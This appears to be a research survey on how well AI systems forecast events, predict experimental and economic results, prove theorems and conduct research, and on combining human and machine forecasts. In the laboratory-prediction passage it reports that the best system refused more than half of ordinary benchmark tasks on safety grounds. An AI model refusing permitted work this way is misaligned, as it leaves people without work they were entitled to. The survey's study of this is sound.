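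Vivalt measures effects in standard deviations of the outcome. If test scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, an error of 0.05 is less than one point. The table shows errors on 862 questions from 21 papers first released in May 2026 or later.

| Forecast | Median error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 | 0.035 |
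| Always zero | Not given | 0.040 |

Astra's squared error was about 40% lower than that of a forecast based only on the average effect. Most of the effects are small, which makes small errors easier to achieve. The comparison includes no human forecasters, so it does not show whether an economist who read the same plans would have done worse.

The models also gave a range meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result 75% to 83% of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. If a funder picked the most promising tenth of the effects by the top of the range instead of the central forecast, 21% to 40% of the choices would change.

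Vivalt screened out papers whose findings had appeared before a model's knowledge cutoff and asked the models to report any result they remembered. They reported none in the final sample, though they recognized results from some excluded papers. A model can use a remembered result without reporting it, so another of her tests is more convincing. She removed up to half of the papers, starting with those the models had forecast best, and the models still beat the average effect. Selection is harder to rule out, because only 1,459 of the 14,103 questions drawn from the plans survived matching and screening. The findings therefore apply to outcomes that researchers later reported clearly.

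### Predicting laboratory results

Predictions of this kind are less consistent in chemistry and biology. In *Science Prediction Universe*, Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had AI agents predict how experiments would rank by result, such as ordering 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. The agents could search the web, run simulations and work for up to eight hours. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and averages 0 for random orders.

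On 100 tasks drawn from recent papers, the best system averaged 0.48 after an adjustment for task difficulty, although it refused more than half of the tasks on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra, which attempted all of them, averaged 0.43. In a typical run, an agent put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. These averages depend on the choice of tasks, which the researchers based partly on Astra's scores in a pilot.

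Another 16 tasks used the team's unpublished experiments, which no model could have seen. Twelve of the 13 systems beat random ranking, but their success varied greatly by task. Every system scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking battery liquids by how well they conduct electricity, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking liquids from the same series by the range of voltages they tolerate.

Astra took almost five times as long at its highest effort setting as at medium effort, and scored slightly lower. The agents often calculated something that was convenient but had little influence on the result. Their rankings also agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), so a majority vote among them would repeat many of their mistakes.

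Two other studies compare models with people. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave both the same evidence about 100 possible advances in AI. People were right on 73.0% of yes-or-no questions and GPT-4o on 52.5%. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the people took part after many of the events had happened. They were told to skip anything they recognized, but vaguer memories could still have helped them. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions about experiments published after March 2025 and found that experts were well calibrated and models poorly calibrated. That conflicts with Vivalt's result, perhaps because the studies differ in their subjects, models and ways of asking for confidence.

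### Research mathematics

Systems have done much better at producing proofs. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, collects problems that its contributors have solved but not published, so a system cannot look up the answer. For the third round, in October 2026, the organizers chose ten problems with proofs of at most 12 pages. Five systems had 24 hours each, with one attempt per problem and no human help. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), about thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had produced each one.

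| System | Models | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic and Google models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Astra alone | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

The scores come from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. First Proof (2026) reports that ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. MerLean used Astra but scored lower than Astra alone, so extra software does not always help. With only ten problems, a difference of two or three may be due to luck.

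Grades ran from −1 to 1, and a system could decline a problem for a score of zero. If a wrong proof scores −1 and a right one scores 1, submitting raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The rule therefore rewards a system that can predict when it is likely to be wrong. Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right.

A complete paper needs more than a correct proof. The experts judged that only four of Astra's ten answers cited earlier work adequately, and a third of ProofCouncil's answers received negative scores for clarity. The contributors had also already found questions worth asking. *First Proof* (2026), which introduced the project, describes its subject as the "final and most well-specified stage of math research".

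### Why a checkable answer helps

Suppose a system finds a correct proof in 20% of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts and can recognize a correct proof, it succeeds 89% of the time. If it cannot recognize one, it has to pick an attempt at random and succeeds 20% of the time.

The benefit depends on how often the check passes a wrong answer. Suppose the system keeps trying until the check accepts a proof, and the check accepts every correct one. If it also accepts one wrong proof in ten, the accepted proof is right 71% of the time. If it accepts half of the wrong ones, that figure falls to 33%. Developers can also use the check in training, by rewarding the attempts that pass.

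*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems and in October 2026 released results on 372 of them, or about one in eleven. The company claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372. This is a remarkable result in mathematics, where the company can filter out the failures, but an adviser whose recommendations were sound one time in eleven would be useless if nobody could tell which ones to follow.

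For 42% of the 372, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. People still have to check that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, and four days after the release nobody had confirmed this. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, all three withdrawn proofs came from the group without Lean proofs. That would happen by chance about one time in five, so it is only slight evidence that Lean prevented errors.

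Without Lean, checking can be slow. The organizers of First Proof found some AI answers in their first round almost impossible to verify, according to the Harvard Mathematics Department. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, notes that the third round also measures the effort of reading wrong proofs. Even so, experts who read a proof closely can usually agree on whether it is right, which is rarely true of a policy paper.

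### Open-ended AI research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent on whole research projects. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for spreadsheets and other tables has changed character. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who had submitted the papers then graded the results, acting as conference reviewers.

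They rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had done all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas.

The work failed when those ideas ran into problems. On the second question, the agent tried six approaches on small or artificial data sets and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. One of the original authors called this "a huge leap, a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". On the first question, the agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five.

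AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than correcting their approach. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft in 15 rounds, and they finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

A second run, with GPT-5.6 Sol on the question about data tables, failed in similar ways, though it used up its budget in just over two days. This makes it less likely that one model or one set of software caused the failures. But two questions are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach. The original authors had spent months on their research. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were known to doubt that AI will soon automate its own development, and they released the reviews so that others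 can check the judgement.

They had also asked 12 collaborators to predict the results. The collaborators' median estimate of the chance of a "weak accept" or better was 30%. Nine of the 11 who described likely failures expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, which did not happen. But most correctly predicted that the papers would fail for lack of creativity and judgement.

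### How well checkability explains the pattern

The systems did well on proofs and badly on open-ended research, but the two tests differ in other ways, including the age of the models. First Proof's third round used newer models, so the second round, which ran from March to June 2026, is a fairer comparison. It included ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the best system solved six or seven of the ten problems. Newer models therefore do not fully explain the gap between proofs and open-ended research.

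Comparing tasks within AI research removes the difference in subject. Kirgis and colleagues cite several projects in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed measure, such as how fast a small language model trains. In those projects, the agent gets automatic feedback after each attempt on whether the change helped. An earlier agent from the same group built and released an iPhone app without help, so the length of a task alone is not the obstacle either.

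Performance seems to depend on whether the system can check its answer while it works. Laboratory predictions are easy to grade once the measurements exist, but an agent cannot run the experiment before it submits a ranking. Forecasters can't check their answers in advance either, yet AI systems have come close to the Pros. Forecasting offers a different kind of check, because thousands of resolved questions are available for training a system and correcting its recurring errors. Past results are also available for comparing research ideas, and fine-tuning on them added 25 percentage points to GPT-4.1's accuracy on that task.

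Checkability does not fully explain how well the systems did. Vivalt's models forecast treatment effects fairly well without special training or any way to test their answers, although she compared them only with simple averages. Both of the rejected papers broke the conference's nine-page limit, which is easy to check. Checking also cannot help a system that never produces a good attempt. The AI reviewers kept rejecting the drafts, but the agents had no better ideas. It is also unclear whether the reviewers could tell good papers from bad ones, because both papers were poor and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

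### Intelligence and policy reports

Readers can check only some of the claims in an intelligence or policy report. If the report forecasts that an army will cross a border by June, they will know in June whether it was right, and a trial can test a predicted effect of a school program. No event will show whether the report addressed the right question or gave the right weight to a rival government's motives. If the pattern above holds, AI systems should be strongest on the claims that can be checked. None of the tests described here involved writing a complete report, so they do not show how well a system would combine both kinds of claim.

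The usual way to judge a whole report is to have experts grade it without knowing who wrote it. AI-written research has already been tested this way through peer review. In 2025, a paper from a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. According to Wen and colleagues, the system's developers submitted three papers that they had picked by hand from 256 candidates. The result shows that the system could produce an acceptable workshop paper, but it relied on people to choose which papers to submit.

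Expert grades are also noisy. NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same papers, and they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Another committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A blind comparison of reports would therefore have to be large. If experts preferred the machine's report 55% of the time, it would take about 400 independent comparisons to put the expected result two standard errors above an even split.

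## Experiments with people who use AI

A person who consults an AI system may do better than they would alone but worse than the system would have done without them. In an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55% of the time, the AI was right 73% of the time, and people who saw the AI's answer before giving their own were right 69% of the time. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses this experiment. It uses "augmentation" to mean that the combination beats the person alone, and "synergy" to mean that it beats both the person and the AI.

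### A forecasting assistant that gave bad advice

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment from November 2023 in which members of the public forecast six quantities about five weeks ahead. These included the number of migrants who would reach Europe across the Mediterranean in December, the number of commercial flights on 31 December, and the dollar-rouble exchange rate. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots, none of which could search the internet. After exclusions, 991 people remained.

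The table shows the average error in each group. For each question, the unit is the standard deviation of the errors in the group with the older model.

| Chatbot | Error on all six questions | Error without the bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|
| Older, weaker model, told not to forecast | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, told to forecast like a superforecaster | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, told to be overconfident and neglect base rates | 0.64 | 0.47 |

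The good assistant reduced errors by 24% and the deliberately biased one by 28%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the biased assistant's own forecasts were worse on all six questions. For example, it overestimated arrivals across the Mediterranean by 471%, while the good assistant overestimated them by 20%.

Part of this is due to one question about bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of how much computing the bitcoin network does. Many participants seem to have confused the hash rate with the price of a bitcoin. The biased assistant led people to much higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without that question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. However, the researchers decided to drop the question only after seeing the data.

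The biased assistant still helped its users a good deal, so an improvement over the control group is weak evidence that the advice was accurate. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers and uncertainty with a capable model made people think harder. Alternatively, even a poor estimate may help people who don't know the right order of magnitude. The biased assistant overestimated the number of flights by 46%, but its users had an average error of 0.03 on that question, compared with 0.39 in the control group. On the rouble question, where a current figure is easy to find, its users did slightly worse than the control group.

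Bad advice may also harm a crowd while it helps its members. Without the bitcoin question, the median forecasts of the biased assistant's users had an average error of 0.28, compared with 0.15 in the control group and 0.11 among users of the good assistant. Shared advice pushes everyone the same way, so fewer of their errors cancel out. With the bitcoin question, the biased assistant's users had the best medians, so Schoenegger and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Fügener and colleagues in which AI advice likewise made individuals more accurate but could make the crowd less so.

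The control group had a weak chatbot rather than none, so the experiment does not quite measure augmentation. Schoenegger and colleagues chose this design so that all participants would put similar effort into the questions. The experiment also does not test for synergy, which would require comparing the accuracy of the assistant's own forecasts with that of the people who used it.

### The Hybrid Forecasting Competition

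IARPA, which had funded the earlier geopolitical tournaments, later ran the Hybrid Forecasting Competition to test whether software could improve a crowd's forecasts. Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues (2023) report in *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* how their system, SAGE, performed between April and November 2019. The trial involved 1,085 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online work site, and 398 questions on subjects such as battle deaths, oil prices and flu cases.

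Benjamin and colleagues randomly assigned SAGE's users to three groups, while IARPA's evaluation team ran a control group on another website. The machine forecasts came from statistical models that extrapolate a series of figures from its past values, not from language models. Charts and model forecasts were available for only 177 of the questions. The table shows Brier scores adjusted for question difficulty, so zero is average and lower is better.

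| Group | People | What they saw | Mean score | Score at the best-quarter mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 538 | No charts or model forecasts | −0.021 | −0.486 |
| Data | 190 | Charts of past figures | 0.051 | −0.472 |
| Model | 158 | Charts and a model forecast | 0.039 | −0.537 |
| Interactive | 199 | Charts and models they could adjust | 0.002 | −0.508 |

Seeing a model's forecast did not make the average person more accurate than the control group. The best forecasters did benefit, and Benjamin and colleagues conclude that people need some expertise to know when to use a model. This evidence is inconclusive. Scores varied more in the model group than in the others, and wider variation improves the cutoff score for the top quarter of forecasters even if the typical person gains nothing.

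The interactive group tested a remedy for algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human advice to a machine's even when both contain the same information. Earlier research had found that people accept an algorithm more readily if they can adjust it, but users in this trial rarely used the controls. A half-hour course on probability and on how far to trust the models seems to have been more useful. People who took it were afterwards about half a standard deviation more accurate than people who had read popular articles about forecasting.

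SAGE's best combined forecast scored 0.3065 and the control group's best scored 0.3398, on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. This 10% improvement was the program's main goal, but little of it came from adding machine forecasts to the final combination. SAGE's averaging method would have produced 31% of the gain if applied to the control group's forecasts alone, and 97% if applied to both groups' forecasts together. SAGE's winning entry used both groups' forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people as the control group's best.

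Machine forecasts may also have helped by improving the human forecasts that went into the average. On questions that the strongest model covered, the combined forecasts of people who could see a model had Brier scores 6% better than those of people who could not. This effect was not statistically significant by itself.

### The average over 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They found 106, which provided 370 comparisons on tasks from reading medical images to writing. To put the comparisons on one scale, they divided each difference in average performance by the standard deviation of individual results, a measure called Hedges' g. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

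| Comparison | Average effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, on tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, on tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
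| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, there was augmentation but no synergy. The result for creative tasks rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although it differs significantly from the result for choices. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not significantly affect synergy.

Comparing the combined result with the better of the person and the AI is slightly harsh, because researchers learn which was better only from the results, and whichever came out ahead probably did so partly by luck. That would lower the average a little even if working together had no effect. The period covered is a more serious limitation, since most of these experiments used image classifiers and other narrow systems, and few tested anything like a current language model. Forecasting is also not quite the same as choosing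 an answer or writing one, though giving a probability seems closer to choosing.

### Knowing when to follow the machine

In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. The person can add accuracy only by recognizing which cases the AI gets wrong. The researchers who tested fake hotel reviews also tested people on identifying birds, using the same design and an AI as accurate as the one for the reviews. People alone identified the birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%.

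A rough calculation shows how the two tasks differ. If the AI's errors are unrelated to the person's, and the person's final answer is right whenever both were initially right, then the only cases that matter are those where exactly one of them was initially right.

| Task | Cases where exactly one was right | Accuracy on these from always following the stronger | Accuracy people achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
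| Hotel reviews | 48% | 69% | 60% |
| Birds | 36% | 61% | 86% |

On the hotel reviews, people did better than chance at choosing between their own answer and the AI's, but they needed to choose correctly 69% of the time just to match the AI. The required rate rises as the AI becomes more accurate relative to the person. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 60%, the person has to choose correctly in 86% of the cases where the two disagree before their involvement improves the results. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust themselves, which would make that rate even harder to reach.

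People both over-rely on AI, by accepting its answer without looking further, and under-rely on it, by dismissing its answer when it is right. Telling them to trust AI more, or less, will correct one error and worsen the other. They do better when they trust it more in the cases where it is more likely to be right.

### Radiologists and double-counted evidence

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues describe an experiment with 180 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. They varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimates of the probability of disease and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The AI alone was more accurate than most of the radiologists, but showing them its estimates did not improve their diagnoses on average. Showing them the clinical history, which the AI lacked, did improve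 their diagnoses.

Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reasoner who had the same information, and found two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated it as independent evidence, although they and the AI were looking at the same image.

Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, so the odds are 1 to 4. A radiologist sees a shadow on the image that raises the odds to even, or 50%. The AI also gives 50%, because of the same shadow. The estimate should stay at 50%, since the AI has added no new evidence. A radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as a separate finding will multiply the odds by four again, reaching 4 to 1, or 80%. A forecaster can make the same mistake by treating an AI system's agreement as confirmation when both have read the same news reports and may be relying on a single article.

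Anchoring can make this worse, because people who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it. A forecaster who reads the machine's 50% first may never form a separate opinion. SAGE's designers used anchoring deliberately, to pull wild forecasts toward a sensible benchmark. This reduces large errors by careless forecasters, but it can also keep careful forecasters from using information the machine lacks. If forecasters write down their own forecast before seeing the machine's, the anchor can't affect that first number, but it can still affect their revision.

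### Consultants, and who benefits most

In *Navigating the jagged technological frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short guide to using it. On 18 tasks about inventing and marketing a product, the consultants with GPT-4 completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated about 40% higher.

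In another task, which had a right answer, consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. About 84% of the consultants without AI reached the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it. This gap shows over-reliance on AI, because many of the consultants who used it could have solved the problem without help. The difference between creative work and choices resembles the one in Vaccaro's pooled results. However, because the researchers chose this task to be hard for GPT-4, the result does not show how often such tasks occur in ordinary work.

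The studies disagree about who gains most from AI.

- Consultants with below-average scores on a preliminary task improved more than the others, by 43% compared with 17%.
- In the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, only skilled forecasters seemed to benefit from seeing a model.
- Schoenegger and colleagues found no difference between the more and less skilled halves of their participants, but they measured skill with only a few short questions.

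These results are compatible if people benefit in different ways. A weak consultant can gain by adopting a draft better than they would have written. A forecaster who sees predictions from a model of about average accuracy gains only by working out when to ignore them, which takes skill. If so, as AI forecasts improve, ordinary forecasters should gain more from copying them, and even skilled forecasters will find fewer mistakes to correct.

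### Whether people can learn to use AI better

People in most of these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results. A typical study consisted of a single session of 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included any condition with such feedback.

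Compared with the better of the person or the AI working alone, the average effect of working together was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. Neither figure clearly differs from zero. The gap was wider when people also saw explanations of the AI's answers. The effect was then +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. Explanations may just make answers more persuasive until people learn which explanations go with wrong answers.

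This evidence is only suggestive, because no study in the set assigned feedback at random, and those that provided it may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Berger and colleagues also warn that people learn less from feedback when it is late or noisy. Feedback on forecasts is usually both. A radiologist could learn an AI's weaknesses from an afternoon of solved cases, but a forecaster would do better to study the system's record on hundreds of resolved questions.

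### Editing a strong forecast

Now that the best AI systems forecast about as well as professionals, a forecasting company needs to know whether its people still improve a system's forecast by editing it. Neither Schoenegger's experiment nor SAGE answers this, because Schoenegger's participants were amateurs working with a 2023 model and SAGE's used simple statistical formulas. A few newer studies come closer to answering it. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot on Polymarket questions in which the value of pairing people with AI depended on a measurable kind of human skill. This supports the view that an average effect over all users hides large differences between them.

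Chakravorti and colleagues let people trade alongside software in prediction markets instead of editing its forecasts. The software traders, trained on the results of 402 attempts to repeat published experiments, bet on whether 30 further findings would replicate. People from the relevant fields read the papers and bet in the same markets. The mixed markets mostly matched or beat markets that contained only software, with exceptions in marketing and education. Each field had only five findings, so one surprising result could change which kind of market did better. The software traders also relied on 41 measured features of each paper instead of reading the text as a language model would, so people had more to add.

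Businesses have more experience of editing, since many companies have software forecast their sales and let planners adjust the figures. According to the summary in *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026), planners can add knowledge of promotions and competitors that is missing from past sales, but their changes can also introduce bias and overreaction. Chakravorti and colleagues describe a large retail experiment by Revilla and colleagues in which automated forecasts did best over short periods with high uncertainty, while human involvement improved accuracy over long periods in stable markets. They also cite a study of a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but total sales fell, so better forecasts did not guarantee better decisions about how much to bake.

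Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, favors "Superforecasters plus AI" over either alone. Schoenegger and colleagues are less sure that human help will stay useful. They compare forecasting with chess, where people were stronger than computers before 1994, could help a computer as its partner for about ten years, and were much weaker after 2004. Chess may be a poor guide because every fact about a position is on the board, whereas a human forecaster may know something that the AI system could not find, or notice that the system has misread the resolution rule.

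Suppose an AI system gives an event a 60% chance and a forecaster changes it to 70%. If the true chance is 70%, the edit improves the expected Brier score by 0.01. If the system was right, the edit worsens the score by the same amount. A person who makes many such edits will improve the forecasts overall only by being right more often than not. Small edits are hard to evaluate. Even if the true chance were 70% every time, it would take about 340 questions for the average improvement to reach twice its standard error, more than three times as many as Metaculus's Pros answered in spring 2026.

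## Statistical combination of human and machine forecasts

An organization with both a human and a machine forecast can combine them with a formula, such as four-fifths of one plus one-fifth of the other, instead of having a person edit the machine's number. Nobody then has to judge case by case when the machine is wrong, which people in the experiments often did badly. The organization still has to choose the weights, and giving all the weight to the more accurate forecast is often a mistake.

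*When Do Language Models Add Value?* (Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji, 2026) studies when a language model is worth adding to an existing forecast, such as a market price. A model has a replacement advantage if it is more accurate than the existing forecast, and combination value if some mix of the two is more accurate than the existing forecast alone. A model can have combination value without a replacement advantage.

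### When a less accurate forecast helps

Let *g* be the existing forecast, *f* the model's forecast and *y* the outcome (1 or 0). Write *d* = *f* − *g* for the disagreement and *e* = *g* − *y* for the existing forecast's error. The combined forecast moves a fraction λ of the way from *g* to *f*:

Combined forecast = *g* + λ*d*

Its error is *e* + λ*d*. Writing E for an average over questions, its Brier score is

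E[(*e* + λ*d*)²] = E[*e*²] + 2λE[*de*] + λ²E[*d*²]

Plotted against λ, this is a U-shaped curve. It is lowest where its slope, 2E[*de*] + 2λE[*d*²], is zero, so

Best λ = −E[*de*] / E[*d*²]

Gain in Brier score = E[*de*]² / E[*d*²]

The best weight is positive if the model tends to be lower than the existing forecast when that forecast is too high, and higher when it is too low. If the model's disagreements with the existing forecast are unrelated to that forecast's errors, E[*de*] is zero and the model adds nothing, however large the disagreements are.

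Here is an example with four questions.

| *g* | *f* | *y* | *d* | *e* | *de* | *d*² | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | −0.06 | 0.04 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.7 | −0.14 | 0.04 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The model's Brier score is 0.2175, worse than the existing forecast's 0.165. But E[*de*] is −0.015 and E[*d*²] is 0.0825, so the best weight on the model is about 0.18, which gives a combined score about 0.0027 below the existing forecast's. A simple average of the two forecasts would have scored 0.171, worse than the existing forecast.

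Weights fitted to four questions are unreliable. If the second question had resolved Yes, the best weight would have been −0.42, which would have moved the combined forecast away from the model's.

The same algebra gives the best weight in terms of the two Brier scores:

Best λ = ½ − (Brier score of *f* − Brier score of *g*) / (2E[*d*²])

A model that is as accurate as the existing forecast should get half the weight. A less accurate model should get some weight if its Brier score exceeds the existing forecast's by less than the average squared disagreement between the two. In the example, the difference in Brier scores is 0.0525, which is less than the average squared disagreement of 0.0825.

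### Why the errors have to differ

The idea of combining forecasts goes back to Bates and Granger (1969), who combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers in *The Combination of Forecasts*. They argued against picking the better forecast and discarding the other, because the discarded one nearly always contains some useful independent information. It may use data that the better forecast ignores, or assume a different relationship between the same variables, though the second kind of difference does not always improve the combination. Granger (2001) recalls that the work grew out of an observation that a simple average of two forecasts had outperformed both, which raised the question of whether a weighted average would do better still.

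In theory, the best weights for combining two forecasts depend on how large each forecast's errors are and how closely the two sets of errors are correlated. Suppose neither forecast is biased, and one's errors are typically 25% larger than the other's.

| Correlation between errors | Best weight on the less accurate forecast | Reduction in the better forecast's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
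| 0 | 0.39 | 39% |
| 0.5 | 0.29 | 11% |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | None |
| 0.9 | −0.40 | 5% |

At a correlation of 0.9, the less accurate forecast mostly exaggerates the better one's mistakes, so moving away from it cancels some of them.

Ideally, the human and machine forecasts would fall on opposite sides of the truth. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of 50 years of research, points out that this rarely happens, because forecasters tend to use overlapping information and similar methods. On yes-or-no questions, even forecasts made independently can miss in the same direction. If an event with a 70% chance does not happen, forecasts of 65% and 75% both look far too high. Errors measured against outcomes are therefore highly correlated, and combining the forecasts usually improves the Brier score only slightly.

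Forecasting companies also have to choose which models to combine. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) at Mantic looked for the best team of five forecasts from five models on 113 Metaculus questions. Grok 4 was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the team's score by about 1.7 points per question, compared with less than 0.1 for leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Those two made similar forecasts, so either could replace the other. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers chose and scored the teams on the same questions and did not calculate confidence intervals.

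### A test on 4,974 questions

Tiwari and colleagues used 4,974 resolved yes-or-no questions to test combinations of existing forecasts with forecasts from four open language models, two from OpenAI's gpt-oss family and two from Meta's Llama family. The existing forecast was a market price for 2,941 questions and a crowd forecast for 1,513. For the other 520, which concerned data series such as economic statistics, the researchers averaged the forecasts of standard statistical models. They gave the language models the question, the date and the resolution rule, but not the existing forecast.

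The researchers went through the questions in date order, so that each combined forecast used only outcomes already known at the time. For each question, the procedure had four steps:

1. Fit one set of weights to all the resolved questions.
2. Fit another set to the resolved questions from the same source, such as Polymarket.
3. Blend the two sets. If the source has *n* resolved questions, its own weights count for *n* / (*n* + 50) of the blend, which is a sixth with 10 questions and half with 50.
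4. Combine the forecasts and recalibrate the result.

Blending keeps a source with a short record from getting extreme weights. Until 150 questions had resolved, the procedure left the existing forecast unchanged.

The best model alone had a Brier score of 0.0946, 24.94% worse than the existing forecast's 0.0757. The combination scored 0.0732, 3.35% better than the existing forecast (95% interval 1.80% to 4.90%). Tiwari and colleagues recalibrated the existing forecast before this comparison so that they would not credit the language models with an improvement that recalibration alone could achieve.

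The improvement of 0.0025 is statistically clear but small, about a tenth of the gap between the public and superforecasters on ForecastBench. Using the same weights for every source would have produced roughly half of that improvement. None of four more complicated methods, including one that built hundreds of decision trees, did better by a statistically significant margin.

The size of the gain depended on the source.

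| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Existing forecast | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 |
| INFER, a forecasting site | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 |
| Statistical models of US economic data | 214 | 0.1678 | 0.1600 |

The gain on Polymarket was small enough to be due to chance, while the other four gains were statistically significant. The Polymarket result fits Vaticinus Research's finding that standard models add almost nothing to market prices.

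Tiwari and colleagues also divided the market and crowd questions into quarters by participation (trading volume, number of traders or number of forecasters). They measured the gains in the last column separately, using a single weight for the average of the four models.

| Participation | Total weight on the language models | Gain in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.20 | 0.0020 |
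| Second | 0.15 | 0.0013 |
| Third | 0.08 | 0.0007 |
| Highest quarter | 0.03 | 0.0001 |

Suppose the market forecast for an event is 70% and all four models' forecasts are 55%. The combined forecast would be 67% with the average weight for the lowest quarter and almost 70% with the average weight for the highest quarter.

The models were less useful in markets with more participation, probably because a large crowd already has most of the information the models would add. The trend remained after the researchers adjusted for the source, how far ahead the forecast was and how close it was to 0 or 100%. But busy markets may differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the trend does not prove that participation itself makes the models less useful. It is consistent with the theory in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026). When human and AI errors are strongly correlated, the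 paper's recommended rule ignores the AI forecast if the human forecast is already precise and uses it more as the human forecast gets noisier.

### Forecasts made after seeing the existing one

When Tiwari and colleagues showed the models the existing forecast, the models became more accurate but less useful to combine with it.

| | Without seeing the existing forecast | After seeing it |
|---|---|---|
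| Model's own Brier score | 0.1017 | 0.0979 |
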